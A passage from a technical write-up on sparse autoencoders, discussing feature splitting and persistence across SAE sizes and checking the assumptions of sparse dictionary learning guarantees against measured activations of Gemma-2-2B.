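The hierarchical version implies that a parent feature lost through splitting should return once the SAE is large enough. The features for words that begin with "a" behave this way. With 512 atoms, one general atom is active for 88% to 100% of the test cases in each of the four groups "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, a general atom covers only 24% to 39% of the cases in three of the groups, which now have their own atoms. With 131,072 atoms, a general atom again covers 93% to 100%, alongside separate atoms for all four groups. The temporary loss disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many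 active atoms as the largest, which supports the view that excessive sparsity causes the splitting.

These results fit the instability findings if common features are stable and rare ones are not. An SAE with 4,096 atoms mostly contains common features, and Paulo and Belrose also saw agreement fall as SAEs grew. Persistence is evidence that some directions do not depend on the size of the SAE or the choice of text. It cannot establish that they are the network's own atoms, because every SAE in the comparison has the same kind of objective. It also provides little evidence about the rare atoms of the largest SAE, because there is no larger SAE to match them against. Because of the instability, a single SAE cannot be treated as a complete list of features, but too little data or too few atoms would cause instability even if the network had a unique set of features.

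The experiments use text embeddings, with one vector per text, whereas most SAEs work on a language model's internal activations, with one vector per token. Peng and colleagues suggest these activations as a natural next test.

### The theory's assumptions, checked against activations

The table compares the guarantees' assumptions with measurements from SAEs. An SAE's supports may differ from the network's, so most of the verdicts are provisional.

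| Assumption | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Gaussian coefficients | Sparse coefficients are zero on many tokens | Met |
| Independent supports | Hierarchies and correlated features | Violated |
| Random signs | Most SAE designs allow only non-negative values, although some features seem to take both signs | Violated in most SAEs |
| Independent values, given the support | No measurement in these studies | Untested |
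| Exactly sparse samples, with k up to about √n | About 200 active atoms in 2,304 dimensions | Probably violated |
| Inverse polynomial error | SAEs leave about 14% of the variance unexplained | Violated by trained SAEs |
| A random portion of supports | Children do not occur without their parents | Violated for hierarchies, otherwise untested |
| Every triple of atoms occurs together | Too few samples in the largest data set | Violated there, otherwise untested |

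The conclusion about sparsity depends on the estimate that Gemma-2-2B has an average of 200 active features per token. Its activations have 2,304 dimensions, so √n is 48, and even the n^(2/3) limit for fully random supports is about 174. The estimate exceeds both before any logarithmic factors are included. The number of active features probably varies from token to token.

Part of the error may come from the simple encoder or from imperfect training, and a better algorithm would remove that part. The rest may be structure that no sparse combination of atoms captures. Only this structure would violate the assumption for the network itself, and these experiments do not separate the two parts.

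The random portion fails because a support drawn at random would sometimes contain "short" without "starts with S", and no text can produce that combination. The semi-random model remains plausible for pairs of features that are correlated but where neither implies the other, since unusual texts may contain one without the other. One could check this with existing SAEs by counting how often each atom is active without the atoms it most often appears with.

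Counting gives an upper bound on how many triples of atoms a dataset can cover. An SAE with 131,072 atoms has about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ triples, and a sample with 128 active atoms covers 341,376 of them. Even if no two samples covered the same triple, the 90 million texts that Peng and colleagues used would cover at most 8% of all triples. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active per sample, about 1.2 million samples would be enough in principle, so 500 million tokens could meet the condition. The condition would still fail for any three features that never occur on the same token.
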